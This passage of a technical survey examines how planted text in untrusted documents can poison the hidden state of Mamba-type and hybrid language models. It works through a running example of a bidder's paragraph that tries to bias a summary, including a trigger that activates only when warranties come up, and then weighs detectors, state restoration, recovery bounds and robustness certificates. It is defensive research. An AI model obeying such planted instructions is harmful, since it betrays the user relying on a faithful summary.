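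*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors forgetting directly. For every token and layer, it tracks the largest multiplier, which belongs to the entry that keeps the most, and raises an alarm when that multiplier drops too low. Its F1 score was 0.961 against ordinary attackers and 0.842 against the strongest attackers who adapted to the detector. This signal is closer to the mechanism than CLASP's because the product of the multipliers is exactly the share of an old entry that survives. However, it doesn't distinguish harmful forgetting from useful forgetting, and a model may have good reason to forget abruptly when a new document begins.

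### Saving the state and restoring it

The program that runs the model can undo the erasure instead of detecting it. A recurrent layer overwrites its state in place, so an earlier state is lost unless the program has saved a checkpoint (*HiState*, 2026). For the file of bids, the program would save the state before page 120, let the model read the suspect paragraph, and then restore the saved state. In a hybrid model, it would also have to remove the paragraph from the attention layers' storage. If the copy is exact, no trace of the attack remains in the model, and this does not depend on a contraction rate.

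Restoring a saved state works. In *Execution-State Capsules*, Su (2026) saved the full state of a hybrid model, overwrote every part of it with an unrelated prompt, and restored it. The model then produced the same tokens it would have produced without the unrelated prompt. When Su restored only the attention layers' storage, the output differed from the first token on.

Identical tokens are good evidence of an exact copy but don't prove it. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns that the output of two runs can match over a limited stretch while their states differ. Su likewise claims that the tokens are identical, but doesn't claim that the scores behind them are.

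Su built the method to save time, and there appears to be no published test of it against hidden state poisoning. Such a test would need little new software. According to *FrontierReplay* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang already store recurrent states so that they don't have to process the same opening text twice. llama.cpp also saves these states, at the boundaries between user messages. Each takes about 50 MiB in the hybrid that *Tandem* (2026) describes. One checkpoint for each of the 300 pages would take roughly 16 GB, so a defender would want to save a state only where untrusted text follows trusted text.

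That boundary is easy to find when a trusted user attaches a stranger's file, but less obvious in the file of bids, where most pages come from people with something to gain. A larger problem is that restoring the state discards everything the model has read since that state was saved. This removes Halden's planted paragraph, but also Halden's prices and delivery dates, which the summary needs.

The assistant could write notes on the bid before the program restores the state, but the attacker's text may influence those notes. Short notes in a fixed format, such as a price and a date, leave less room for this. Su's method can also start several separate runs from one saved state. In a test with two such runs, each matched a run that had read everything from scratch. The assistant could therefore read each bid in its own run, with the rule on page 3 intact every time, and pass on only the few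 fields it needs.

*Safin-1* (2026) describes a design in which the state evolves as usual while the model keeps snapshots of it from chosen points in the text and can consult them later. A snapshot from page 3 would survive any erasure on page 120. But the model would still have to consult the right snapshot, and an attacker's text might influence that choice.

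## Does a guarantee for one layer cover a whole model that writes text?

The recovery bounds for single layers assume that both runs receive identical inputs after the attack. In a complete model such as Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, every layer above the first takes its input from the layers below it, and that input differs between the runs until the lower layers have recovered.

### Differences in a stack of layers

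Write the update of a higher layer as h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t), where x_t is now the output of the layers below. The attacked run receives a slightly different x̂_t. Subtracting one run from the other gives, for the difference e_t = h_t − ĥ_t,

e_t = A(x_t) e_{t−1} + [A(x_t) − A(x̂_t)] ĥ_{t−1} + [b(x_t) − b(x̂_t)]

The term A(x_t) e_{t−1} is the old difference, which fades as before. The two brackets add new differences, because the runs now erase different amounts and write different content. For a single entry of a Mamba state, Humphries and Midgley arrange the terms as

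e_t = a_t e_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)(c_t − ĉ_t) + (a_t − â_t)(ĥ_{t−1} − ĉ_t)

where a_t is the multiplier and c_t is the target towards which the token moves the state. A changed step size does no harm if the state is already at its target, because it then makes no difference how far the state moves.

A Mamba layer still forgets when the layers below it differ slightly between the two runs. Humphries and Midgley prove that if the number going into softplus changes by ζ, the step size changes by at most a factor of e^ζ. A change of 0.1 therefore alters the step size by at most 11 percent, and the layer forgets at nearly the same pace in both runs. Each token moves the difference in the layer's state part of the way towards a limit that depends on how much the lower layers still differ. As those layers recover, the limit falls to zero and the higher layer recovers too, provided that the sum of its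 step sizes grows without bound.

There is also a general theorem. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, use the fact that a hierarchy of contracting systems, in which each one influences only those above it, also contracts. The proof needs a changed metric, because a difference in a lower layer can make the higher ones diverge for a while. Suppose that each layer contracts at a rate of 0.9, and that a difference of size d in one layer adds at most 5d to the difference in the next. Give each layer a hundredth of the weight of the layer below it, and let S be the weighted sum of all the differences. After one more token, the new sum S′ satisfies

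S′ ≤ 0.9 S + (5/100) S′

so S′ is at most 0.948 S, and the whole stack contracts almost as fast as a single layer. The price is the overshoot constant, which grows by a factor of 100 with every layer and reaches 10⁴⁶ for 24 layers.

Yoshihara and colleagues' decay function for stacked LSTMs contains a similar product, with one constant per layer for how strongly that layer reacts to its input. The table uses their formula, with the other constants set to 1, to show how long a difference at the bottom of 24 layers takes to shrink a thousandfold by the time it reaches the top.

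| Reaction of each layer to its input | Tokens if λ = 0.9 | Tokens if λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 30,000 |

Going from 1 to 100 multiplies the bound by 10⁴⁶ but only about doubles the number of tokens. The results in the table require a uniform rate λ, which an ordinary Mamba layer doesn't have.

### Normalisation and residual connections

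Normalisation keeps the inputs of the deeper layers bounded, but it can also magnify small differences. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides the result by their spread. If the entries are nearly equal, the spread is close to zero, so dividing by it makes small differences large. Humphries and Midgley found that normalisation in one of their trained models magnified small differences by a factor of at most 3.9 on real inputs, but by about 653 on an input whose entries were all equal. A guarantee that covers every possible input has to allow for the larger factor.

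A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer can stretch a difference by a factor of g, the two together can stretch it by 1 + g. Over 64 layers, the factor can reach about 450 when g is 0.1, and 2 × 10¹⁹ when g is 1. Residual connections store nothing from one token to the next, so they don't slow forgetting. But they let a bottom layer that forgets slowly pass its remaining difference straight to the final output.

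Humphries and Midgley bounded each of the two blocks in their model separately and didn't combine the results. In the version with limited step sizes, their certificates allow one block to stretch a small change by a factor of 9.3 million and the other by 6.1 million. Multiplying these by each other and by 653 gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ for the two blocks. If a recovery bound contained a constant that large, the bound would grow by about 42,000 tokens at the slowest forgetting rate the model guarantees.

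The real stretching is probably much milder than the bound allows. The strongest attacks that Humphries and Midgley found stretched a change by a factor of between 2 and 60 per block. They also compared the bound with random perturbations stage by stage. The gap widened by a factor of 18 to 39 at the recurrence and by 98 to 147 at the gate and output projection that follow it, so better theorems about the recurrence alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

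Bounds can be much tighter when the text is known. For small changes around a given input, Humphries and Midgley computed a bound at most 12.7 times what their attacks achieved. Such a bound might help certify the last part of a recovery, when the runs are already close, but only for that text.

Xie and Alanwar proved a result for whole stacks of Mamba-type layers, including normalisation and residual connections. If every token's vector changes by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the range their method computes for each layer is at most a constant times ε, however long the text is. They describe the constant as "possibly astronomical". The theorem covers slight changes to every token's vector, but an attacker can replace whole tokens.

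### Attention keeps the attack within reach

In a hybrid model, the attacker's tokens remain available to the attention layers. For each new token, these layers average the vectors stored for earlier tokens, weighting each vector by how well its token matches the new one. An attacker's token can match as strongly after 100,000 tokens as after ten.

Suppose Halden's paragraph on page 120 of the file of bids includes an instruction that applies only when the text discusses warranties. The clean and attacked runs might agree for 170 pages and then differ on page 291, where warranties are first mentioned. The recovery time runs until the last difference between the runs, so stable recurrent layers give no useful bound on it.

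Long texts do dilute the attack, but far too slowly. If the attacker's k tokens can outscore each of n other tokens by at most s in the matching, their combined weight is at most

k eˢ / (k eˢ + n)

With 50 attack tokens and a score advantage of 10, this bound falls below 1 percent only after about 110 million tokens, far more than Kimi K3's context of about a million.

Even this estimate covers only the first attention layer. In the higher attention layers, the model also stores vectors for the harmless tokens after the attack, and it computes them from outputs that the attack has changed. If a program deleted the stored vectors for Halden's paragraph after a thousand more tokens, the vectors for those later tokens would still carry traces of the paragraph.

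A limited attention window makes a guarantee possible. With a window of 2,048 tokens, like RecurrentGemma's, a token can directly affect one attention layer for only the next 2,047 tokens. Higher layers extend its reach because they read vectors that lower layers computed while the token was still in view. With eight such layers, it can act through attention alone for up to 8 × 2,047 = 16,376 tokens. If normalisation keeps the inputs bounded, there is also a limit on how much each windowed layer can amplify a difference between inputs. These layers can then be combined in a cascade with contracting recurrent layers, and the attack's effect on the whole stack fades, as does the effect of the rule on page 3.

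### When the model writes its own input

An attack can keep affecting a model through the text it writes, even if the model's state loses old information immediately. For example, suppose a model has only two tokens, A and B. Its state stores just the latest token, and the model writes that token again with probability 0.999. Each update erases everything older from the state, which is the strongest contraction possible. But if the attack ends in B where the clean run has A, the attacked run will probably go on writing B hundreds of times. The difference between the two runs' next-token probabilities shrinks by only 0.2% per written token, so a thousandfold reduction takes 3,451 tokens. If the model always writes the more likely token, the difference never shrinks.

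Supplying text breaks the loop. In this example, one harmless token given to both runs makes them identical. A model with a longer memory needs more harmless text before it begins to write. The bound below on how much it needs is an original derivation, not a published result.

Suppose both runs receive the same t tokens after the attack, and their next-token scores then differ by at most Cλᵗ. A contraction bound has this form, where C is the readout's Lipschitz constant times the largest state difference the attack can leave.

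The model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If each score changes by at most ε, the probability of a set of tokens rises most when every score in the set goes up by ε and every other score goes down by ε. This increase is at most tanh(ε/2), which is less than ε/2. The total variation distance between the runs' next-token distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. With ε = Cλᵗ, this distance is at most Cλᵗ/2.

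For two distributions at this distance, we can pair the random choices in the two runs so that they pick different tokens with a probability equal to the distance. As long as the runs have picked the same tokens, their inputs have also been the same, so the bound on the scores still applies to the next token. If m harmless tokens come between the attack and the first written token, adding up the chances of a first disagreement gives

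P(the written texts ever diverge) ≤ Cλᵐ/2 + Cλᵐ⁺¹/2 + … = Cλᵐ / (2(1 − λ))

With C = 20 and λ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.043 at m = 1,000. At m = 0 it is 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

| Contraction rate λ, with C = 20 | Harmless tokens before the bound drops below 1 | Harmless tokens for a bound of 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 13,809 |

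The bound covers the model's entire output, however long. If 1,000 harmless tokens follow Halden's paragraph, the summary is at most 4.3 percentage points more likely to favour Halden than in the clean run, however one defines favouring.

The bound holds only if the rate λ applies to every text, including any text the model might write. An ordinary Mamba model has no such rate, and a hybrid with unlimited attention has no fading bound of this kind. The bound also depends on how tokens are picked. Many programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and a temperature of 0.1 makes C ten times as large, which raises 4.3 percent to 43 percent. The bound does not protect a program that always picks the highest-scoring token, because the leading scores may be so close that a small change alters which token it picks.

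Once the texts diverge, the inputs differ and the bound no longer applies. If every token always keeps some minimum probability, the runs will eventually write the same long passage by chance, and contraction will then bring their states together. In principle, the attack's influence on the writing therefore fades even at m = 0. But with C = 20 and λ = 0.99, the guaranteed minimum chance that the texts agree from any given token onwards is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰.

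When an assistant uses tools, the loop also includes what the tools return. A slightly different search query can bring up a different web page, so that thousands of input tokens differ between the runs.

### The small-gain condition

The small-gain condition is a standard engineering test for feedback loops. It requires the product of the gains around the loop to be below 1, where a system's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a lasting difference in its input. A difference then shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

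Kozachkov and colleagues point out that connecting two stable systems doesn't in general produce a stable one, even when both are linear. For example, two systems might each store one number and, at every step, keep half of it and add c times the other's number. Alone, each system halves any difference between two runs at every step, and its gain is c/(1 − 0.5) = 2c. When the systems are connected with c = 0.4, the product of their gains is 0.64, and every difference shrinks to at most 0.9 times its size per step. At c = 1, the product is 4, and some differences grow by 50% per step.

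In a language model that is writing, the loop consists of the network, which turns tokens into scores, and the sampling step, which turns scores into the next token. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, the sampling step has no finite gain, because near a tie an arbitrarily small change in the scores replaces one token with another. Random sampling is gentler on average. We can reuse the derivation above to find the condition under which the loop contracts on average. Let L be the readout's Lipschitz constant, L_x the factor by which a change in a token's vector can change the state, and δ the largest distance between any two token vectors. If the states differ by d, the next tokens differ with probability at most Ld/2, and a different token adds at most L_x δ to the state difference. The expected difference after one more token is therefore at most (λ + L L_x δ/2) d, which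 is smaller than d if

L L_x δ < 2(1 − λ)

The left side is an upper limit on how much swapping one token can change the next scores. At λ = 0.99, it has to be below 0.02. In ordinary English, swapping one token can easily change the probability of the next from 1 percent to 90 percent, which requires at least one score to change by 3.4 or more. The right side is never larger than 2, so a model whose scores change this much cannot satisfy the inequality at any contraction rate.

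Failing the test doesn't prove that a model will never recover. The two-token copying model also fails it, but its runs slowly come together under random sampling. Still, a weaker condition on the gains wouldn't guarantee recovery in general. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), which relies heavily on arguments of the small-gain type, describes a class of control loops for which its robustness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. To cover models that fail the test, a proof has to use more than the size of the loop's gains.

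Kozachkov and colleagues choose the signs of the connections between contracting networks. In the simplest version, they link the networks in pairs, so that the matrix carrying signals one way is minus the transpose of the matrix carrying them back. The effects of the two matrices on the distance between runs then cancel, however strong the connections are. But this requires linear connections and continuous time. In discrete steps the cancellation is only partial. If the first of the two one-number systems above adds the second's number and the second subtracts the first's, each with c = 1, differences still grow by about 12 percent per step. Sampling a token is also far from linear, so this method can't stabilise a model that writes text.

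### What control researchers can prove for Mamba

In a control loop, the model predicts how a machine will behave, a controller uses the prediction to choose an action, and the machine's measured response becomes the next input. This loop is easier to analyse than text generation because engineers design the controller to move the machine towards a target. Even so, *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* reports successful experiments but no proof of stability. A controller with a Mamba predictor brought a simulated oscillator to rest from all 100 random starting points and steered a small laboratory device with two rotors.

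According to the paper, an existing theorem would give exponential stability if both the machine and the predictor had finite Lipschitz constants and the prediction errors met a proportional bound. Mamba's softplus and SiLU activation functions have finite Lipschitz constants, but the exponential function that produces the multipliers has one only on a bounded range. Mamba also multiplies the output of its recurrent path by that of a gate, and a product of two functions with finite Lipschitz constants may not have one. For example, x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but x times x gets steeper without limit. The paper shows that the product does have a finite Lipschitz constant if both factors are also bounded.

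The experiments also don't test recovery, because the controller resets Mamba's state to zero at every control step. A false reading therefore can't persist in the state from one step to the next. The paper suggests that these resets also make the controller more sensitive to measurement errors.

Zakwan and colleagues prove exponential stability for a complete loop containing a state-space model, a controller and an observer, which estimates the model's state from its outputs. Their model has a single layer, and its recurrence uses the same matrices at every step, so it lacks the selective update that distinguishes Mamba. The proof also requires the nonlinear maps before and after the recurrence to be bi-Lipschitz, which limits how much they can stretch or shrink a difference between inputs. A sampling step in the loop would break both limits, because it can turn a tiny difference in scores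 into a different token when the scores are nearly tied, and it can also turn quite different scores into the same token.

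## What have robustness certificates for recurrent networks covered so far?

Most robustness certificates are for classifiers, which read an input and give it one label, so they don't cover the feedback loop of a model that writes text. Researchers have computed such certificates for trained LSTMs since 2019.

Suppose a network labels a film review "positive", and an attacker may change the review within a stated limit, for example by swapping words for near-synonyms. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that every permitted version gets the same label. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, express the task as finding a minimum. For each wrong label, take

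margin = score of the right label − score of the wrong label

and find the lowest margin that any permitted version can produce. If it is positive for every wrong label, the attacker can't change the answer.

Finding the exact minimum margin is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. Most certifiers instead compute a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves robustness. If the bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose.

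### How bounds pass through a recurrent network

A recurrent network that reads n words applies the same update n times in a row, as Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). A certifier can therefore work through the updates one at a time. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives every number a lower and an upper limit and computes the limits at each step from the previous step's limits.

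Take a network whose state is a single number, with a gate f_t and new content c_t:

h_t = f_t h_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) c_t

Suppose the state starts at 1, c_t is 1 for every token, and the attacker's permitted changes can move the gate f_t anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The new state is a weighted average of 1 and 1, so it is always 1. But interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately, as if f_t could be high in one and low in the other.

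| Token | Range of f_t h_{t−1} | Range of (1 − f_t) c_t | Range of the state | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.72 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.72 to 1.32 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.288 to 0.792 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.688 to 1.392 | 1 |

If the network outputs "positive" whenever the state exceeds 0.7, the proof succeeds for texts of one or two tokens but fails at three, even though the attacker has no influence. The range in this example stays within 0.67 to 1.5 because the gate always removes at least 40 percent of the old state. Longer memory makes the problem worse. If the gate can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1, the upper limit rises by 0.1 with every token, without bound.

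A certifier can avoid this error by keeping f_t as a symbol, since f_t × 1 + (1 − f_t) × 1 equals 1 whatever f_t is. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to LSTMs and GRUs. When an LSTM multiplies a gate by another signal, the product forms a curved surface, which POPQORN encloses between two planes. It then substitutes backwards through the steps until the bounds on the scores depend only on the original inputs.

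The planes only approximate the surface, so every recurrent step still adds some error. *STR-Cert* (2024) reports the effect of this error on systems that read words in photographs. As the permitted change grew, the share of certified images fell more steeply for two LSTM-based designs than for a Transformer that predicts all the letters in parallel.

### Digits, speech and film reviews

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster way to place the planes. Its certifier, Prover, fits a plane to sampled points of the surface, then shifts the plane until it lies entirely on one side of the surface. Prover can also prepare five candidate planes for each bound and search for the mixture that most improves the final margin. With this search, it took 348 seconds per image for changes to the first strip of a digit image, compared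 with 2,160 for POPQORN.

Cert-RNN (2021) used zonotopes, which are like boxes with slanted sides and so can record that two numbers rise and fall together. In *RNN-Guard* (2023), Zhang, Du and colleagues combined each zonotope with an ordinary box and kept only the overlap. They also trained networks to have good certificates when every word in a review may change. They present this as the first certified defence against changes to many frames (a frame is one step's input), but POPQORN and Prover had already certified digit networks even when every strip could change.

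| Work | Network | Input | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, POPQORN | LSTM, 32 units | digit image in 4, 7 or 14 strips | every pixel, by up to the certified amount | average certified amount 0.0202, 0.0165 or 0.0099 |
| Ryou and colleagues, Prover | LSTM, 32 units | digit image in 4 or 7 strips | every pixel, by up to 0.01 | 91% or 63% certified |
| Ryou and colleagues, Prover | LSTM, 2 layers of 50 units | one spoken word, 35 possible labels | noise at −110 or −100 dB | 75% or 46% certified |
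| Cert-RNN, tested by Zhang and colleagues | LSTM, 32 units | film review | every entry of every word vector, by up to 0.03 | 0.69% certified |
| Zhang and colleagues, RNN-Guard | LSTM, 32 units | film review | the same | 65.29% certified |

Prover's percentages are shares of the inputs the network already labelled correctly, while the film-review percentages are shares of the whole test set.

In the digit results, the bounds loosened quickly as the number of strips grew. From 4 strips to 14, the change that POPQORN could certify fell by half, while the change that a real attack needed rose from about 0.25 to 0.31. The attack therefore needed a change 13 times the certified one at 4 strips and 32 times at 14, which suggests that the longer networks were harder to certify but not easier to fool.

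The permitted changes are also very small. Noise at −100 dB has a peak 1/100,000 as high as that of the speech. A 16-bit recording can't represent anything smaller than about 1/33,000 of its maximum level, so Prover's certificates at −100 dB cover changes smaller than the rounding in an ordinary audio file.

RNN-Guard's much higher rate comes mainly from training. With ordinary training, the same kind of LSTM could be certified on only 0.41 percent of reviews. RNN-Guard's training lowered the LSTM's normal accuracy by just over one percentage point, but each pass through the data took 3,487 seconds instead of 9. However, a person typing text can change a word's vector only by using another word, which will usually move the vector much further than 0.03.

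Ryou and colleagues found that all the methods they compared certified smaller changes to early strips than to late ones. They explain that errors in the bounds for an early strip pass through every later step. Ko and colleagues saw a similar pattern for pen strokes, but their explanation was that an early stroke affects more of the digit's shape. Both explanations may be right. In a contracting network, however, the effect of an early change fades, so the network should tolerate larger changes to early inputs. These certifiers tend to be weakest for an attack that ended long ago, which is where a recovery bound is strongest.

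### Replacing, inserting and deleting words

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) certified models against changes that an attacker could type. They gave each word in a film review up to eight similar words as substitutes and let the attacker replace any number of words. The median review had about 10³¹ permitted versions. For each word, the certifier draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its substitutes. Interval bound propagation then carries these boxes through the network to bound its output.

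The simpler defence of giving all similar words the same vector fails because chains of similar words can link words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up with the same vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead trained their networks to reduce the worst-case loss computed from the intervals. Their LSTM was certifiably correct on 63.0 percent of 1,000 test reviews, and the strongest attack they ran left it correct on 64.7 percent. The bound was therefore nearly tight, even though reviews can run to hundreds of words. For an LSTM with ordinary training, the figures were 0.0 and 6.9 percent. Training can evidently keep bounds tight on long texts. It may have helped that this LSTM bases its label on the average of its hidden states over the whole review rather than on the final state alone.

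An attacker who can only substitute near-synonyms can't turn a paragraph about delivery dates into an order to favour Halden. Other certificates cover different edits. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes ARC, a certifier for recurrent networks that covers a set of string transformations specified as small programs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) limits edits by Levenshtein distance, the number of single insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

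Randomised smoothing instead runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. The proof uses only the votes, so it applies to models of any size, recurrent or not. In the survey by Li and colleagues, smoothing had been used to certify models on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs, while interval and plane methods had got no further than a reduced version called Tiny ImageNet. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the model, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the copies are a random sample.

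For text, the random alteration can be deletion. Suppose each copy loses each token with probability q, and the attack span has m tokens. With probability qᵐ, a copy loses the whole span, and what remains is exactly as likely to come from the clean text. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the vote by at most

1 − qᵐ

This holds for any tokens in the span, so it is much closer to a guarantee against planted text than a limit on pixels or synonyms is. With q = 0.95 and an attack of five tokens, a label's share of the vote changes by at most 23 percentage points, so a label with more than 73 percent is safe. But real attacks are longer. To get nearly the same protection against 50 tokens, q has to be 0.995, so each copy keeps only one token in 200. A classifier might still recognise the topic of a long document from so few tokens, but the rule on page 3 of the file of bids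 would be unreadable in nearly every copy.

### State-space models

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, can make the model more robust but gives no proof of robustness. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried it on five designs that read images one pixel at a time. S4, DSS and S5 use the same coefficients for every pixel, Mamba varies them between pixels, and Mega adds attention to a fixed recurrence.

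On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each, a strong suite of attacks reduced an ordinary Mamba model's accuracy from 72.6 percent to 0.4 percent. After one common form of adversarial training, its accuracy was 58.7 percent on clean images and 33.1 percent under attack.

Qi and colleagues warn that errors may "explode" in models whose coefficients depend on the input. Their theoretical argument is that, as Mamba's step size Δ approaches zero, the coefficient that scales what a token writes grows without limit, because its formula divides by Δ. But the formula also multiplies by Δ. For one entry of the state, it reduces to

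B̄ = B (e^{aΔ} − 1) / a

which goes to zero with Δ. With a = −1 and Δ = 0.001, B̄ is about a thousandth of B. A tiny step therefore can't cause an explosion.

Their measurements are more persuasive. After a second form of adversarial training, the mean squared difference between the clean and attacked signals grew more than 40-fold across Mamba's recurrence, far more than in the fixed designs. The difference itself grew roughly sixfold, which is large but not an explosion. Because the attack altered pixels throughout the sequence, the experiment measured sensitivity during an attack, not how long the effect lasts afterwards.

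Mamba's accuracy under attack did not stand out as poor either. After the first form of training, Mamba was the most accurate of the five designs at 33.1 percent, and Mega was the least accurate at 25.8. After the second form, Mega was the most accurate at 37.5 percent, while Mamba reached 29.9, slightly below S4 at 30.6. Qi and colleagues also found that a small learned rescaling of the recurrent output raised DSS's accuracy from 32.6 to 37.6 percent, about the same as Mega's.

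In 2026, Humphries and Midgley certified the separate blocks of a two-block Mamba-type model, and Xie and Alanwar developed interval bounds for Mamba-type models that apply to texts of any length. The largest LSTM certified by the methods above has four layers of 256 units each, and Ryou and colleagues used it to recognise movements from motion-sensor data. It has roughly 2 million weights, while Mamba-2.8b has more than a thousand times as many.

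### Certificates and recovery bounds compared

| | Robustness certificate | Recovery bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | usually small changes or listed substitutes | any tokens in the attack span |
| Output covered | the label for the whole input | every output after the recovery limit |
| Text covered | usually one known text | any text after the attack, if one contraction rate holds |
| Effect of more text | the bound usually loosens | the bound tightens |
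| Harm during the attack | covered, within the permitted change | not covered |
| Loss of earlier information | covered if the label depends on it | not covered |

In a small experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to read between 3 and 10 words and report whether the first and last were the same. The attacker could replace all the words in between, up to eight of them, with any words in the vocabulary. The certifier proved the answer correct for all 1,000 test sequences.

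The middle words act as an attack span that can contain anything, and the proof covers the output one word after the span ends. It also shows that the network retains the first word, which no contraction bound can show. A network could do this by storing the first word in one part of its state and letting each new word overwrite the rest. But the task is tiny and depends only on the first and last words. It is usually impossible to tell in advance which parts of a document a language model will need.

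Certifiers could also address recovery directly by starting from a range that contains every state the attack could leave the network in, rather than a range of inputs, and then using the actual text that follows. In the one-number network above, suppose the state could be anywhere from −1 to 1 and the later tokens all have f_t = 0.5 and c_t = 1. The range narrows to 0 to 1, then 0.5 to 1, then 0.75 to 1. The false widening disappears because the gates are known exactly.

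For a single Mamba layer, this calculation is exact for each entry once the layer's short convolution no longer covers the adversarial input. In an LSTM and in the higher layers of a Mamba model, the gates or multipliers are still uncertain, so the bounds can loosen again. Yoshihara and colleagues certified recovery times for small LSTMs in control systems, but none of these works certifies a recovery time for a language model, even on a single known text.

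## What does a model lose when stability is enforced?

A recovery guarantee that covers every possible attack span also covers every passage that a user wants the model to remember. Let R be a contracting model's longest possible recovery time at tolerance ε, over all attack spans and all texts that may follow them. Suppose two versions of the file of bids differ only on page 3, where one forbids printing the prices and the other allows it. The changed words count as an attack span, so R tokens later, the model's scores under the two versions differ by at most ε. If following the rule requires a larger difference, the model can no longer follow it.

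This argument uses the actual recovery time, R, which is at least as long as the model's longest useful memory. A better proof could only lower the computed limit towards R, so it can't remove the trade-off. The argument also applies to δISS, or to any other guarantee of a single finite recovery time for all spans and all later texts.

This argument assumes that an attacker can write anything a user can write. If only the user could produce a certain marker token, instructions with that marker might persist through every attack. Contraction can't treat marked instructions differently, because it applies to every pair of states, regardless of which tokens produced them.

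### Parity

The limit causes errors in some tasks, such as parity, where the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) point out that the state has to distinguish odd from even after every symbol. Changing the first bit changes the right answer at every later position, however long the string is.

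Take a model that contracts at rate λ, and give it two strings that differ in the first bit and are identical after it. If the states differ by at most D after that bit, the outputs n bits later differ by at most LDλⁿ, where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the readout. Let the output be a single score that must be at least m for "odd" and at most −m for "even". The two scores then have to be at least 2m apart, so LDλⁿ ≥ 2m, which means

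n ≤ log(LD/2m) / log(1/λ)

The right-hand side is the recovery limit with a tolerance of 2m. For example, if LD/2m = 1,000 and λ = 0.99, the model can handle strings of at most 688 bits.

A recurrent model could compute the parity of a bit string of any length by storing a single number and flipping its sign at every 1. This update has a contraction factor of exactly 1, so any error in the stored number would persist forever.

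Parity is unusual because it depends on every bit. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for a task that depends on remembering just one symbol. The network has to accept an "a" followed by any number of "b"s and reject a string made only of "b"s. Each "b" applies the same contracting update, which draws all states towards a single fixed point. After enough "b"s, the states for the two strings are so close that any continuous readout gives nearly the same output for both, although the correct outputs are 1 and 0.

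As Paaßen and colleagues stress, this theorem applies only when strings can be of unlimited length. For any finite set of strings, some contracting network can in principle tell them apart. How far back a real network can remember depends on its contraction rate.

Adding an external memory can overcome this limit. A classifier decides when to save the network's state and when to restore a saved one. With a suitable underlying network, the extended model can simulate any finite-state machine, but it no longer contracts, because restoring a saved state can bring back information from the distant past.

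### Stable networks as finite windows

A definite memory machine's output depends only on the last k input symbols, for some fixed k. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiño (2003) prove that such machines can approximate any contracting recurrent network as closely as desired, even on inputs of unlimited length. Conversely, for every definite memory machine, there is a contracting network that simulates it.

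Hammer and Tiño also found that contraction helps generalization. If the contraction rate is fixed in advance, a network trained on enough examples is guaranteed to perform about as well on new data from the same source, whatever that source is. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee. Networks with small initial weights are contracting, so they start training biased toward recent input.

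Miller and Hardt extended the finite-window result, which they had proved for a model's predictions, to training. They compare a full stable model with a copy that sees only the last k tokens, starting both from the same weights. Distant tokens have little effect on the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change the weights, so the two gradients differ by at most γkλᵏ for some constant γ. Training could still amplify this difference over many steps. Miller and Hardt bound the amplification and show that after N steps the weights of the two models differ by at most

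αγkλᵏ N^(αβ+1)

where the step size is α/t at step t and β measures how quickly the gradient changes with the weights. Because λᵏ shrinks exponentially, a large enough k makes the difference as small as desired, and this k doesn't depend on the length of the training texts.

The window the theorem requires can be extremely large, because the proof allows β to grow like 1/(1 − λ)³. With the remaining constants set to 1 and 10,000 training steps, the required window is roughly 88,000 tokens at λ = 0.9 and 900 million at λ = 0.99. Far shorter windows were enough in the experiments.

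The equivalence suggests a simpler way to guarantee recovery. Before the model answers a question about a document, the program can clear the state and have the model reread only the last k tokens. Older tokens then have no effect, whatever the weights are, so this also works for an ordinary Mamba model. If the model has to produce an output at every token, this method multiplies the computation by up to k. Enforced stability avoids the extra computation, but it doesn't give the model a longer memory than a window would.

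### The cost in small language models

To measure how much performance is lost when stability is enforced, Miller and Hardt trained one-layer tanh networks and LSTMs on four tasks. They tuned the settings for the unconstrained networks, then retrained with the same settings, pushing the weights back into a stable range after every step. For the tanh network, this meant keeping ‖W‖ below 1. For the LSTM, they limited the size of the inputs, the forget gate's bias and each row of several weight matrices.

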